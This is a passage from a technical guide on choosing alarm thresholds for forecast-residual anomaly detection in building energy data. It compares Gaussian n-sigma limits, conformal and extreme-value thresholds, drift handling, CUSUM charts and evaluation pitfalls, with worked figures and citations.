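These bounds are too loose for setting n because they allow for error distributions that no forecaster produces. The single-peaked distribution that reaches 4.9% has 85% of readings exactly equal to the forecast and the rest spread evenly within 4.5σ of it. At 3 a.m., a limit of 62σ is 310 kW but the forecast is only 200 kW, so even a complete power cut would not raise an alarm.

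The bounds are more useful for checking μ and σ. If the errors have one peak and clearly more than 4.9% of normal readings lie beyond 3σ, the shape of the error distribution cannot explain the excess, so μ or σ must be wrong. The remedy is the scale correction described earlier or a better forecaster.

### Why Twitter dropped the three-sigma rule

*Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning* (Hochenbaum, Vallis and Kejariwal, 2017) describes a case at Twitter where both μ and the assumed shape of the distribution were wrong. Twitter first looked for anomalies in measures such as tweets per second and processor load by flagging values more than three standard deviations from the mean. This rule could catch large global spikes but missed values that were unusual only for their time of day. Splitting the series into two windows, each with its own σ, did not help. Production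 data were also "seldom, if at all, normal", and their distribution often had several peaks, which widened σ and hid true anomalies.

One alternative to the n-sigma rule subtracts the trend and the daily pattern, then tests the remaining values. It compares the value farthest from the centre with a limit, removes that value, and repeats the calculation on the rest. A more robust version uses the median instead of the mean, and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from the median, instead of the standard deviation. A single extreme value can shift the mean by any amount, but the median remains robust with up to half the data anomalous.

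Twitter applied the three-sigma rule to raw values, not to forecast residuals. Much of the rule's failure therefore came from using one μ for all hours. The method that replaced it still assumes Gaussian data when setting its limits, so the case is stronger evidence for forecasting before setting limits than against Gaussian limits on residuals.

Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives the right σ only for Gaussian data, as with the median-based scale factor described earlier. For Student-t errors with ν = 4, the estimate is 22% too small, and a three-sigma rule based on it flags 3.0% of normal readings, compared with 1.3% using the true σ. *An Open-Access Benchmark of Statistical and Machine-Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) also found that, in battery data, the factor 1.4826 gave more false positives than one calculated from the 75th percentile of the data's standardized distribution.

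### Skewed errors

Some series have a long tail on only one side. Suppose the building's car chargers have a median load of 50 kW at some hour, and the logarithm of the load is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.4. The load then has a mean of 54 kW and a standard deviation of 22.6 kW. A three-sigma rule accepts everything from −14 to 122 kW. It can't flag a complete outage, and it flags 1.3% of normal readings, all of them high.

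One remedy is to forecast the logarithm of the load. The three-sigma limits are then 50·e^(±1.2), or 15 and 166 kW, with 0.135% of normal readings beyond each. The Box–Cox transformation, (y^λ − 1)/λ, generalizes this with a parameter λ fitted to the data, and it becomes the logarithm as λ approaches 0. A transformation works well if errors grow with the level of the series. The logarithm is undefined at zero, however, and no transformation of the load can thin fat tails on both sides of a forecast that moves from hour to hour.

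The other remedy keeps the forecast in kilowatts and uses two limits. In the charger example, the correct limits are −1.7σ and +5.0σ. One can estimate them by taking a quantile at each end of the signed held-out z-scores. Each limit depends on about half as many extreme readings as a single limit on |z|, so it is less certain. If only excess demand matters, all the allowed false alarms can come from the upper limit.

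### Changing the output distribution

A forecaster can learn the tail by outputting a Student-t distribution in place of a Gaussian. The network outputs μ, a scale s and, optionally, ν. For fixed ν, the negative log-likelihood is, up to a constant,

ln s + ((ν + 1)/2) · ln(1 + (y − μ)²/(νs²)).

The standard deviation is σ = s√(ν/(ν − 2)), which exists only if ν exceeds 2. Setting ν = 2 + ln(1 + eᶜ) for a raw output c keeps ν above 2.

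Under a Student-t distribution, the loss grows with the logarithm of a large error instead of its square. For the faulty 1,000 kW reading at 2 p.m., the error term is 312.5 under the Gaussian and 14.4 under a Student-t with ν = 4 and the same σ. A few faults in the training data therefore distort σ much less.

The detector should then flag on the tail probability rather than on |z|. With ν = 4, a reading 5σ from the forecast has a two-sided probability of 0.21%, equivalent to a Gaussian z-score of 3.1. Maximizing the likelihood fits ν mostly to ordinary readings, which far outnumber extreme ones, so the tail probability remains an extrapolation. Because extreme readings are scarce, it is safer to start with one ν for all hours than with a separate ν for each time step.

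A mixture of Gaussians suits a series with distinct operating states, such as a chiller that is on or off. The network outputs a weight, a mean and a standard deviation for each component. The probability of a reading above y is the weighted sum of the components' upper-tail probabilities, Σ wₖ·Φ((μₖ − y)/σₖ). Toto's mixture of Student-t distributions can represent both multiple operating states and heavy tails.

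Counts are better modelled with a distribution designed for them than with a Gaussian. In *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi et al. (2026) forecast hourly pedestrian counts at 58 counters in Melbourne. The variance of the counts was 21.7 times their mean, too large for a Poisson distribution, in which the two are equal, so they used a negative binomial distribution. Their forecaster's 90% intervals contained 87% of outcomes, compared with 83% for a rival graph network of almost the same accuracy. They attribute the difference to the rival models' Gaussian outputs, though the models differ in other ways too.

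### Limits taken from held-out z-scores

The most direct approach is to ignore the shape and read n off past z-scores. Conformal prediction does this with a small correction that gives a guarantee. Braun, Berta and colleagues (2025), in *Multivariate Standardized Residuals for Conformal Prediction*, describe the version that uses |y − μ|/σ, the absolute z-score:

1. Compute |z| for N held-out normal readings.
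2. For a chosen false alarm rate α, compute k = (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up.
3. Use the k-th smallest |z| as n.

Eight weeks of data give N = 1,344 scores. For α = 0.27%, k is 1,342, so n is the third-largest score. If the new reading is not anomalous and its score is exchangeable with the others, meaning that every ordering of the N + 1 scores is equally likely, then its score is equally likely to take any rank. The chance that it exceeds the third largest of the others is therefore 3/1,345, or 0.22%, whatever the distribution of the scores.

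That figure is an average over possible calibration sets. For 95% of sets of 1,344 independent scores, the true rate is between about 0.05% and 0.54%, or 4 to 47 false alarms a year. The guarantee does not remove this uncertainty, which comes from having only a few extreme readings.

A conformal p-value computed from N held-out readings can't be smaller than 1/(N + 1), so no valid threshold gives a lower false alarm rate than that. The held-out data must therefore last at least as long as the desired average gap between false alarms, whatever the sampling rate. For example, one false alarm a year requires a year of held-out readings. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) sets α = 0.001 for data sampled every ten seconds, which means a false alarm roughly every three hours. Reducing that to one a week would take a week of held-out data.

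The software by Hennhöfer and colleagues can smooth the held-out scores into a continuous curve. This produces smaller p-values, but the guarantee no longer holds once the scores are smoothed.

#### One limit for all hours

The conformal guarantee also averages over inputs. Braun and colleagues show that z-scores have the same distribution for every input exactly when

y = μ(x) + σ(x)·W,

where W is noise whose distribution doesn't depend on x. The errors at each hour may then differ in size but not in shape. If the errors are Gaussian at night and Student-t with ν = 4 in the afternoon, a single limit of n = 3.9 gives the intended 0.27% on average, but 0.01% at night and 0.53% in the afternoon. Separate limits for blocks of hours fix this, at the cost of fewer held-out scores for each.

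In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) use this kind of limit to keep robots away from people. Their network predicts body movements and the uncertainty of those predictions. They use the Gaussian limit during training, but afterwards replace it with a quantile computed from held-out data for each joint and time step, because the Gaussian value would be exact only if the errors were Gaussian. They also warn that errors tend to grow faster than the predicted uncertainty in unfamiliar situations, so the guarantee is unlikely to hold in them.

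#### Gaussian and data-driven limits compared

The Melbourne study compares thresholds on two years of clean data, after calibration on the preceding six months. The target for the conformal methods was 1%.

| Threshold | Actual false alarm rate | Range over the test period |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 3σ | 4.7% | 2.1% to 8.3% |
| Fixed 5σ | 0.6% | 0.1% to 1.9% |
| Conformal, set once | 2.4% | 1.1% to 4.1% |
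| Conformal, updated over time | 1.1% | 0.8% to 1.4% |

The 3σ rate is 17 times the Gaussian rate, and the 5σ rate is about 10,000 times the Gaussian rate. The shape of the error distribution can't be the only cause. A conformal limit makes no assumption about shape, but one that was set once and not updated raised 2.4 times as many false alarms as intended, because pedestrian traffic changed after calibration and the scores were no longer exchangeable. Setting the limit from the data corrects for shape but not for later changes in the data, which the next section covers.

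In *A Comprehensive Forecasting-Based Framework for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Karami, Jalali and Ghassemi (2025) applied several thresholds to the residuals of a recurrent neural network on 58 benchmark series. The three-sigma rule had the best F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, at 0.688, against 0.652 for a limit at the 95th percentile of past absolute residuals. But the percentile rule is designed to flag 5% of normal readings and the three-sigma rule 0.27%, so the gap could reflect the different rates as well as the different methods. The reported false positive rates are also suspect, because for every forecaster they equal exactly one minus the accuracy, which suggests that they include missed anomalies. The choice of forecaster mattered far more than the choice of threshold, with F1 scores ranging from 0.344 to 0.688 across forecasters.

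### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory estimates rates beyond the largest value seen so far. Dutch engineers faced this problem after the flood of 1953, when they had to decide how high to build dikes against storms worse than any on record. The theory's main result for this purpose is that, for most common distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high limit follow approximately one family, the generalized Pareto distribution. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, turned this into a way of setting alarm thresholds called peaks-over-threshold. Applied to |z|, it works as follows:

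1. Choose a starting limit t, for example the value that 98% of the N held-out scores fall below.
2. Collect the M scores above t and subtract t from each.
3. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to these excesses by maximum likelihood. It has a scale s and a shape γ, and the chance that an excess is larger than x is (1 + γx/s)^(−1/γ).
4. For a target rate q, set n = t + (s/γ)·((qN/M)^(−γ) − 1).

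The shape parameter γ is 0 for a Gaussian tail and positive for a fat one. Student-t errors with ν = 4 have γ = 0.25, and fitting the tail above their 98% point, t = 2.65, should give s of about 0.81. For q = 0.27%, the formula gives n = 2.65 + 3.24 × 0.65 ≈ 4.8, close to the exact 4.7. For one false alarm a year, it gives n ≈ 11.2, while the exact value is 10.6.

These figures use the true γ, which a builder has to estimate. Eight weeks of data have only 27 scores above the 98% point, so the standard error of γ is about 0.24. Changing γ by one standard error either way, with s held fixed, gives limits between 4.3 and 5.4 for 24 false alarms a year, and between about 7 and 22 for one a year. With a full year of scores, the range for one false alarm a year narrows to between 9 and 14.

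*Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for robust modeling of heavy-tailed time series* (2021) gives a forecaster's output distribution generalized Pareto tails. It explains that a starting limit set too high leaves too few excesses for a stable fit, while one set too low includes ordinary readings that don't belong to the tail.

Siffer and colleagues tested the method on Gaussian noise, and the estimated threshold approached the correct one as readings accumulated. They then looked for scanning attacks in network traffic, calibrating on 1,000 values from one day and monitoring traffic the next day. With q = 0.01%, the method detected 86% of the malicious traffic, with false positives below 4%. Those percentages are of individual network connections, but the method tests time windows, so they don't show whether the method achieved q. The theory assumes independent readings from an unchanging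 distribution.

Peaks-over-threshold is now among the most widely used ways of setting thresholds, according to *Unified Taxonomy for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection using Deep Learning* (2026). *FourStat* (2026) includes a test on nine types of anomaly, using only series that its model had already solved by its own criterion, so the remaining difficulty was where to set the threshold.

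| Threshold | F1, average of the nine types |
|---|---|
| Mean + 3 standard deviations | 0.29 |
| Mean + 5 standard deviations | 0.42 |
| High quantile of training scores | 0.29 |
| Peaks-over-threshold | 0.49 |

Peaks-over-threshold beat the three-sigma limit on all nine types and the five-sigma limit on eight. On eight types, the fixed limit improved with every step from two to five standard deviations, so a higher limit might have closed some of the gap. The thresholds were also applied to reconstruction errors, not forecast z-scores. Even the best method reached only 0.49 on series where a good threshold should have been available, and *FourStat* calls thresholding an open problem.

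*Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) combines the two data-driven approaches by fitting a generalized Pareto tail to the held-out scores to get below the 1/(N + 1) floor. The combined method loses the finite-sample guarantee because its coverage is correct only in the limit of large samples and under certain assumptions, as *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains.

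With eight weeks of held-out data from one building, a conformal limit can meet a budget of two false alarms a month but not one a year, and the tail fit is too uncertain to make up for the missing data. Pooling z-scores from similar buildings helps more. A hundred buildings provide 134,400 scores in eight weeks, enough for a conformal limit with one false alarm per building every 15 years, provided that the error distribution has the same shape in all of them. The pooled scores provide less information than the same number of independent scores if one heatwave causes large errors in every building on the same afternoon.

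## When the series changes or errors come in runs

A limit set from held-out z-scores gives the intended false alarm rate only if later readings behave like the held-out ones. But buildings change, and a forecast that is wrong at noon is often wrong at 1 p.m. too. Faults also end up in the data used to train the forecaster and its σ.

### Drift

Suppose the building replaces its gas boiler with heat pumps that add 10 kW at every hour. At 3 a.m. the z-scores then average 2 instead of 0, and the three-sigma rule flags 16% of nights. At 2 p.m. the same 10 kW is half a σ, and the rule flags 0.6% of afternoons. More frequent alarms at the quietest hours are therefore an early sign of drift. The mean residual shows the drift more directly, because a week of 3 a.m. residuals averages 10 kW with a standard error of 1.9 kW. If a new control system instead halves the noise, a 3σ limit becomes a 6σ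 limit and the alarms stop.

### A detector that needed eight sigma

In *LSTM for Model-Based Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Eiteneuer and Niggemann (2018) encountered drift with a detector much like the one described here. Their forecaster is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network that carries a memory from one time step to the next. It outputs a mean and the logarithm of σ for each signal, and its loss, z² + 2 ln σ, is twice the Gaussian NLL. Learning σ together with the mean made training harder, so they held σ fixed in a first stage, a version of the warm-up described earlier. The network's inputs describe the state of the system, such as whether a valve is open, and never include past readings of the quantity it forecasts.

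They first tried it on a simulated water tank. Water drains out at a rate proportional to the square root of the level, and a valve opens when the level reaches a lower threshold and closes at an upper one. The network had to predict the outflow from the valve's position alone. In the simplest version, with a single memory cell, the cell's value varied steadily with the true water level. A simulated blockage then cut the outflow by 25%. The first reduced readings were still within the normal range of outflows, so a fixed limit would have missed them, but they immediately fell outside the 3σ band.

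The second test used a year of power demand at a Dutch research institute, recorded every 15 minutes. Eiteneuer and Niggemann trained the network on data from 2 January to 21 March, a period without holidays, and gave it only two inputs, which marked the start of each day and each week. The training residuals were almost indistinguishable from a Gaussian, but in summer demand fell well below the winter pattern. They chose a threshold of 4σ to mark this summer shift and one of 8σ for anomalies.

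At 8σ the detector found all eight holidays, including 25 and 26 December. It also flagged two other days, which were counted as false positives. One was a Saturday that looked almost like a working day, and the other was the last day of the year, when power dropped sharply after a normal day. Both days were unusual, and a building manager might well have wanted to know about them. Precision was 0.95 and the detection rate was 0.31. The detection rate is low partly because the labels count every reading on a holiday as anomalous, even though holiday nights look like any other nights.

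Eiteneuer and Niggemann count it as a strength of their approach that a user can calculate the false alarm rate from the Gaussian without having measured any anomalies. Their 8σ threshold undercuts this, because it can't have been chosen to meet a target false alarm rate. A Gaussian error would exceed 8σ only about once in 23 billion years of 15-minute readings. The training residuals were close enough to Gaussian to support a threshold of 3σ or 4σ. The higher threshold mostly accommodates a forecast that was wrong for months.

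Widening the limit to allow for drift makes it miss more faults. With a correct forecast, an 8σ limit misses 98% of 6σ faults, whereas a 3σ limit misses 0.1%. During the drift, the limit is also more sensitive in one direction than the other. If a normal summer reading lies 4σ below the winter forecast, a further fall of 4σ reaches the limit, but a rise has to be 12σ. The method worked on the holidays because a missing working day is a very large deviation, but it would be a poor choice for detecting smaller ones, such as those from a faulty chiller.

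The learned σ could not have revealed the problem because it measured the noise around the winter pattern. Eiteneuer and Niggemann say that they modelled only the noise in the data, not uncertainty from missing information. The network had no input indicating the season. With a full year of training data and the outdoor temperature as an input, it could probably have forecast much of the summer shift.

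### Following the drift

When no input explains a change, the forecaster has to be refitted, but refitting on the latest 12 months responds slowly. One month after the heat pumps arrive, only a twelfth of the training data contains them, so a network with no input marking the change would raise its 3 a.m. forecast by about 0.8 kW of the missing 10 kW. A faster remedy is to leave the network unchanged and add the average residual of the last two weeks to its forecast, separately for each four-hour block of the day. Each average uses 56 readings, so its standard error is about 0.13σ if the errors are independent.

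The scale of the errors can be updated in a similar way, with a running average of the squared z-scores:

s²ₜ = 0.99 · s²ₜ₋₁ + 0.01 · z²ₜ.

The detector multiplies the next σ by s, the square root of an exponentially weighted average of z². The weight of a reading halves every 69 hours, so the average is about as precise as one of 200 equally weighted readings, which gives s a standard error of 5%. A single faulty reading with z = 25 would raise s from 1 to 2.7, so it is sensible to cap z² at 9 in the update. For Gaussian errors, the cap lowers the average by only 0.5%.

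The offset should be corrected before the scale. The heat pumps raise the mean z² at 3 a.m. from 1 to 5, so an uncapped scale correction for the night would widen the three-sigma band around the old forecast to 166–234 kW, whereas the correct band is 195–225 kW.

Conformal limits can be updated too. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues adjust the alarm level from the realised error rate and treat the guarantee as an ideal that the updated limit tracks. The usual rule of this kind, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, is

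αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − flagₜ),

where α is the target rate, flagₜ is 1 if the reading was flagged and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed. The limit at each step is the value that a share αₜ of the held-out scores exceeds. Every flag lowers αₜ and so raises the limit, and every quiet reading lowers it slightly. After T readings, the realised rate differs from α by at most about 1/(γT), whatever the data do. For γ = 0.005 and a year of hourly readings this is 2.3 percentage points, which is a weak promise when the target is 1%.

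The speed γ has to be chosen carefully at the low flag rates of an n-sigma detector. With α = 0.27% and γ = 0.005, one flag takes αₜ from 0.27% to −0.23%. The limit is infinite while αₜ is negative, and αₜ takes 170 hours to climb back to zero, so the detector can't flag anything for a week after every alarm. A γ ten times smaller avoids this but follows the drift more slowly. The rule also counts every flag as an error, even when a real fault caused it, so a long fault raises the limit and the detector misses the fault's later hours.

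#### When recalibration does not help

The noise can change faster than any recalibration schedule. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, looked for hidden AI training sites in recordings of electricity load. One of the methods was a textbook test for loads that pulse at a steady frequency. The test compares the strength of each hour's fluctuations with their long-run average and sets its threshold from theory, assuming that the background noise is the same every hour. It should have raised a false alarm in one hour out of 1,000.

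On recordings without a hidden site, theory predicted 0.12 false-alarm hours out of 120 at a laboratory in Berkeley, but the test produced between 37 and 110, depending on its settings. On the Caltech campus, theory predicted 0.084 out of 84, and the test produced 27 to 84. The test did similarly badly on the hours used to compute the long-run average, so stale data can't be the main cause. Parshall attributes the failure to background noise that differed from hour to hour. A detector with one σ for all hours also assumes that the noise level stays the same.

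Thresholds learned from each meter's own history did better, though not reliably. Parshall set them using one week of data, aiming for one false alarm a day, and counted alarms over the next two weeks. The count was within a factor of two of the target in 21 of 34 combinations of meter, season and settings, but well above it in eight. Setting the threshold on a more recent week made no difference overall, with better results in 16 of the 34 cases and worse results in 16.

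One threshold was set at the largest change in the calibration week, and it became useless because a single piece of switching had caused that change. Another was set at the seventh-highest hourly score, so one event could not throw it off. This is a reason not to base a limit on the single largest held-out z-score. Parshall states that the appendices containing these figures are AI-generated, so the exact counts deserve some caution.

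### False alarms in bursts

Errors come in runs when something the forecaster can't see lasts for several hours, such as a thick layer of cloud or a conference in the building. Suppose the z-scores of neighbouring hours have a correlation of 0.9, which is high but possible for a forecast made a day ahead. The three-sigma rule still flags 24 normal hours a year on average, but once an hour is flagged, the next one has a 45% chance of being flagged too. The 24 hours then fall into about 13 runs, and several runs may come on the same day. The manager might get no alarms for six weeks and then several in one evening, which would look just like a lasting fault.

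The average product of neighbouring held-out z-scores shows whether errors come in runs. It should be near zero, with a standard error of 0.027 for eight weeks of hourly data. If it is clearly positive in one-hour-ahead forecasts, the forecaster could have used the last error to improve the next forecast. For example, if the average is 0.9, adding 0.9 times the last error to the next forecast would shrink σ at 2 p.m. from 20 to 8.7 kW.

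This correction has the drawback of one-step forecasts described earlier. A fault that adds 80 kW has a z-score of about 9 in its first hour and less than 1 from then on. A day-ahead forecast avoids this, but its errors are correlated. When the alarms come in bursts but are otherwise fair, the simplest remedy is to merge alarms less than, say, six hours apart into one incident and count incidents against the alarm budget.

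### Persistence rules

A persistence rule raises an alarm only when several readings deviate together. Users often add one to suppress isolated false alarms, but it also allows a lower limit, which helps detect small lasting faults. If the rule requires two readings in a row beyond the same limit on the same side, and errors are independent and Gaussian, a limit of 1.78σ gives one false alarm in 370 readings, the same as the three-sigma rule. It then takes 26 readings on average to detect a lasting 1σ shift, compared with 44 for the three-sigma rule. It is slower for large shifts because it needs two readings to raise an alarm. The two rules are equally fast at a shift of about 2.6σ, and *New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications* (2010) likewise reports that its two persistence rules outperform the three-sigma rule for shifts up to 2.6σ.

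These figures depend on independence even more than the three-sigma rule does. If neighbouring z-scores have a correlation of 0.9, about 400 normal hours a year complete a pair beyond 1.78σ, instead of about 25. Adding a persistence rule to reduce false alarms from a detector with correlated errors can therefore increase them, unless the limit is set using held-out sequences.

### Cumulative sums

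A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until they amount to strong evidence. It keeps one sum for rises and one for falls:

C⁺ₜ = max(0, C⁺ₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

C⁻ₜ = max(0, C⁻ₜ₋₁ − zₜ − k).

Either sum triggers an alarm when it exceeds a limit h. The allowance k makes both sums drift back towards zero when nothing is wrong. The best k for detecting a shift of δ standard deviations is δ/2. The slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026) trace this choice to the sequential probability ratio test, which adds up log-likelihood ratios reading by reading. For a shift of δ, the log-likelihood ratio of one reading is δz − δ²/2, or δ(z − δ/2), so each step of the sum is proportional to this ratio. The slides also give k and h in units of σ, so the same design works for any series once its readings are z-scores. For the building, errors of 5 kW at 3 a.m. and 20 kW at 2 p.m. add equally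 to the sum.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, where the mean rises to about 56.5 from the eighth reading on. The first five readings after the change have z-scores of 1.95, 1.89, 1.86, 1.14 and 1.43, all well below 3. With k = 0.5, the upper cumulative sum over those readings is 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and 5.91, so it passes the usual limit of h = 5 on the fifth.

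The sum also gives an estimate of the shift, k + C⁺/N, where N is the number of readings since the sum was last zero. Here the estimate is 0.5 + 5.91/11 = 1.04σ, or 5.2 units. It is lower than the true shift of about 6.5 units because six of the 11 readings came before the change.

The table gives the average number of readings up to the first alarm when errors are independent and Gaussian. The last column is for an exponentially weighted moving average, Eₜ = λzₜ + (1 − λ)Eₜ₋₁, which raises an alarm when its distance from zero exceeds a limit. With λ = 0.2 and the chapter's settings, the limit settles at ±0.98.

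| Lasting shift | Three-sigma rule | Two in a row beyond 1.78σ | Cumulative sum, k = 0.5, h = 5 | Weighted average, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 108 | 38 | 40 |
| 1σ | 44 | 26 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The cumulative sum detects a 1σ shift four times as fast as the three-sigma rule, with fewer false alarms. The gap widens when fewer false alarms are allowed. At one false alarm a year in an hourly series, the n-sigma rule needs n = 3.9 and takes about 470 hours on average to detect a 1σ shift, while the cumulative sum needs h ≈ 7.9 and takes about 16 hours. The n-sigma rule is still faster for shifts of 3σ or more, so the two work well together, each allowed half of the false alarms.

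More elaborate versions of these charts seem to add little. Knoth, Woodall and colleagues (2021), in *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods*, examined charts that feed one chart's output into another, as well as persistence rules added to cumulative sums and weighted averages, and found no benefit over the standard charts. Earlier studies had favoured the new charts partly because those studies assumed that the shift occurs as soon as monitoring starts. Some of the new charts also give old readings more weight than recent ones, so they perform worse when a process has run normally for a while before it changes.

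A fault is likely at the very start only if monitoring begins just after a repair that may not have worked. In that case, starting both sums at h/2 instead of zero cuts the average delay in detecting a 1σ shift from 10.4 readings to 6.4, and shortens the average gap between false alarms only from 465 readings to 430.

#### Correlated errors again

These charts respond to runs of errors in the same direction. *Control Charts in the Presence of Data Correlation* found that the weighted average's ability to detect shifts is quite robust to correlated data, but the false alarms still have to be controlled. If neighbouring z-scores have a correlation of 0.3, the weighted average lies beyond its limit in 2.1% of normal hours, compared with 0.33% for independent errors. At a correlation of 0.9, the figure is about 24%. To control the false alarms, the limit can be raised until the chart, run over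 held-out z-scores in their original order, gives a number of alarms that fits the budget. Shuffling the scores first would destroy the runs and make the limit far too low.

A cumulative sum can't distinguish a fault from a legitimate change. The heat pumps would set it off within hours, and someone would have to find out why. If the change is legitimate, the offset correction can absorb it and the sums restart from zero. Recording the offset at that point is useful because an automatic correction would also absorb a fault such as a leaking valve. Comparing the current offset with the one at the last inspection shows how much the correction has absorbed since.

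### Anomalies in the history

Many detectors estimate σ from a recent window of residuals. Suppose the window covers 24 hours, the true σ is 5 kW, and one of the hours has an error of 40 kW. The estimate becomes

√((23 × 5² + 40²)/24) ≈ 9.5 kW.

A second fault a few hours later, with an error of 25 kW, is 5σ by the true standard deviation but only 2.6σ by this estimate, so the three-sigma rule does not flag it. The window hides later faults in this way for a full day after the first.

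A σ estimated from the median absolute deviation barely changes. In this example it rises from about 5 to 5.2 kW, and the second fault still has a z-score of 4.8. However, when errors are Gaussian, this estimate needs about 2.7 times as many readings as the ordinary one for the same accuracy. With only 24 readings its standard error is about 24%, compared with 14% for the ordinary estimate, so a longer window is advisable.

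Another remedy is to mask flagged readings, or leave them out of the window. Masking also removes the largest normal errors, so σ comes out slightly too small, the rule flags more normal readings, and σ shrinks again. With a 3σ cutoff, σ settles 1.5% too small, which is harmless. With a 2σ cutoff, it settles 27% too small, and the rule then flags 15% of normal readings instead of 4.6%.

Masking can also keep σ from adapting after a genuine change, because every new reading may be flagged and left out. Capping the residual at 3σ instead of dropping it avoids this. The 40 kW error then counts as 15 kW, σ rises to 5.8 kW, and the second fault is still 4.3σ from the forecast.

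#### Anomalies as inputs to the forecast

A forecaster that uses recent readings can start to predict a fault as if it were normal. Uray, Messineo and colleagues (2026) show this in *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, using an early version of Google's TimesFM on data from a water treatment plant. The model forecasts each sensor from its previous 100 readings. Its error spikes when an anomaly begins and again when it ends. Once all 100 readings lie inside the anomaly, the error falls to nearly zero, because the model forecasts the faulty behaviour as accurately as normal behaviour. A model fitted once to a long stretch of normal data does not adapt to the anomaly in this way. The evidence comes from one model on one plant, but the mechanism applies to any forecaster that relies on a short recent window.

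Eiteneuer and Niggemann avoided this by leaving past demand out of the inputs. On a holiday, an earlier LSTM that used past demand treated the missing morning rise as a late start, while their network detected the missing power much sooner. Their network's detection rate was 0.31, compared with 0.17 for the earlier one, at almost the same precision. But without past demand, their network kept forecasting winter demand when summer came. A forecaster that uses recent readings adapts to such drift, but it also adapts to lasting faults and stops flagging them. Leaving past readings out is also impossible for a series that has no separate inputs, such as a heartbeat.

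A compromise is to replace each flagged reading with its forecast before making the next forecast. The fault then stays visible, but the forecast becomes less certain the longer this continues, so σ has to grow as it would for a longer forecast horizon. After a day or two of unbroken flags, a person should decide whether to accept the new level as normal.

#### Faults in the training data

A learned σ is most dangerous where faults recur under the same conditions. Suppose the load on normal afternoons has a mean of 500 kW and a standard deviation of 20 kW, and a chiller fault adds 100 kW on a share ε of afternoons in the training data. If no input distinguishes the faulty afternoons from normal ones, the network learns a mean of 500 + 100ε kW and a variance of 20² + ε(1 − ε) × 100² kW².

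| Share of faulty afternoons | Learned μ | Learned σ | z-score of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 kW | 20 kW | 5.0 |
| 2% | 502 kW | 24 kW | 4.0 |
| 5% | 505 kW | 30 kW | 3.2 |
| 10% | 510 kW | 36 kW | 2.5 |

A larger fault also inflates σ, so its z-score approaches a limit of √((1 − ε)/ε) as the fault grows. This limit is exactly 3 when ε is 10%, so faults on one afternoon in ten typically do not exceed 3σ, whatever their size. A single pooled σ would be less affected because the faults make up only 0.4% of all hours. An input-dependent σ is inflated mainly at the hours when the chiller fails.

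Training, removing readings beyond 3σ and training again works when 2% of the readings are faults, because most of them stand out in the first round. At 10%, most of the faults remain after every round. It is safer to plot the learned σ against hour and temperature and look for a physical reason wherever it is unusually large, or to compare it with the σ of similar buildings. Maintenance records can show whether the hours with a large σ coincide with past repairs. Capping nσ at the size of the smallest fault that must not be missed also helps. If an extra 100 kW always warrants a visit, the detector should flag a residual of 100 kW even where the forecaster predicts a σ of 36 kW.

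## Testing the detector on labelled anomalies

Counting alarms on normal weeks gives the false alarm rate but not the miss rate. Measuring misses requires readings that someone has labelled as anomalous, for example from maintenance records. Such labels are scarce and often wrong, and some common scoring methods give high scores to random guessing.

### Splitting the data

A fair test uses three stretches of data, ordered in time:

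1. normal readings, to train the forecaster
2. later normal readings, to correct σ and choose n
3. labelled readings from a later period still, which the builder scores once.

Changing n after seeing the score turns the labelled readings into tuning data, so a second test on them will tend to score too high. The bias is small when there are many labels. In *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions*, a study of home solar heating systems, Ebmeier, Ludwig and colleagues (2025) chose a threshold on part of their 25,496 labelled test days and applied it to the rest, and the score barely changed. The score is less reliable for a building with only 20 known faults. If the detector catches 16, the detection rate is 80%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 58% to 92%.

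When the data covers several buildings, it is better to hold out whole buildings. Ebmeier and colleagues trained on 30 heating systems, validated on nine and tested on 44 others, because their detector has to work on a new system from its first day.

### Precision, recall and areas under curves

Recall is another name for the detection rate, one minus the miss rate. F1 is 2 · precision · recall/(precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. Many papers report F1 at the threshold that maximizes it, but that threshold may not suit the building. If one hour in 1,000 is anomalous and each anomaly is a 4σ shift, F1 peaks at 0.67 near n = 3.7. But if a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is about n = 2.75, where F1 is only 0.23.

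Other measures don't need a threshold. The AUROC, described earlier, is the chance that a random anomalous reading has a higher score than a random normal one. For the 4σ faults it is 0.995, even though three flags in four are false at n = 3. The area under the precision-recall curve, or average precision, is about 0.7 for the same detector, which better reflects the false flags. A random score has an AUROC of 0.5 and an average precision equal to the share of anomalous readings, here 0.001.

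### Point adjustment

A fault often lasts for many readings, and one alarm may be enough for someone to act on it. According to *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), Xu and colleagues introduced point adjustment in 2018 for this reason. This method counts a whole labelled stretch as detected if the detector flags any reading in it. In the survey's worked example, this raises recall from 0.2 to 0.79 and F1 from 0.32 to 0.85 without any change to the detector.

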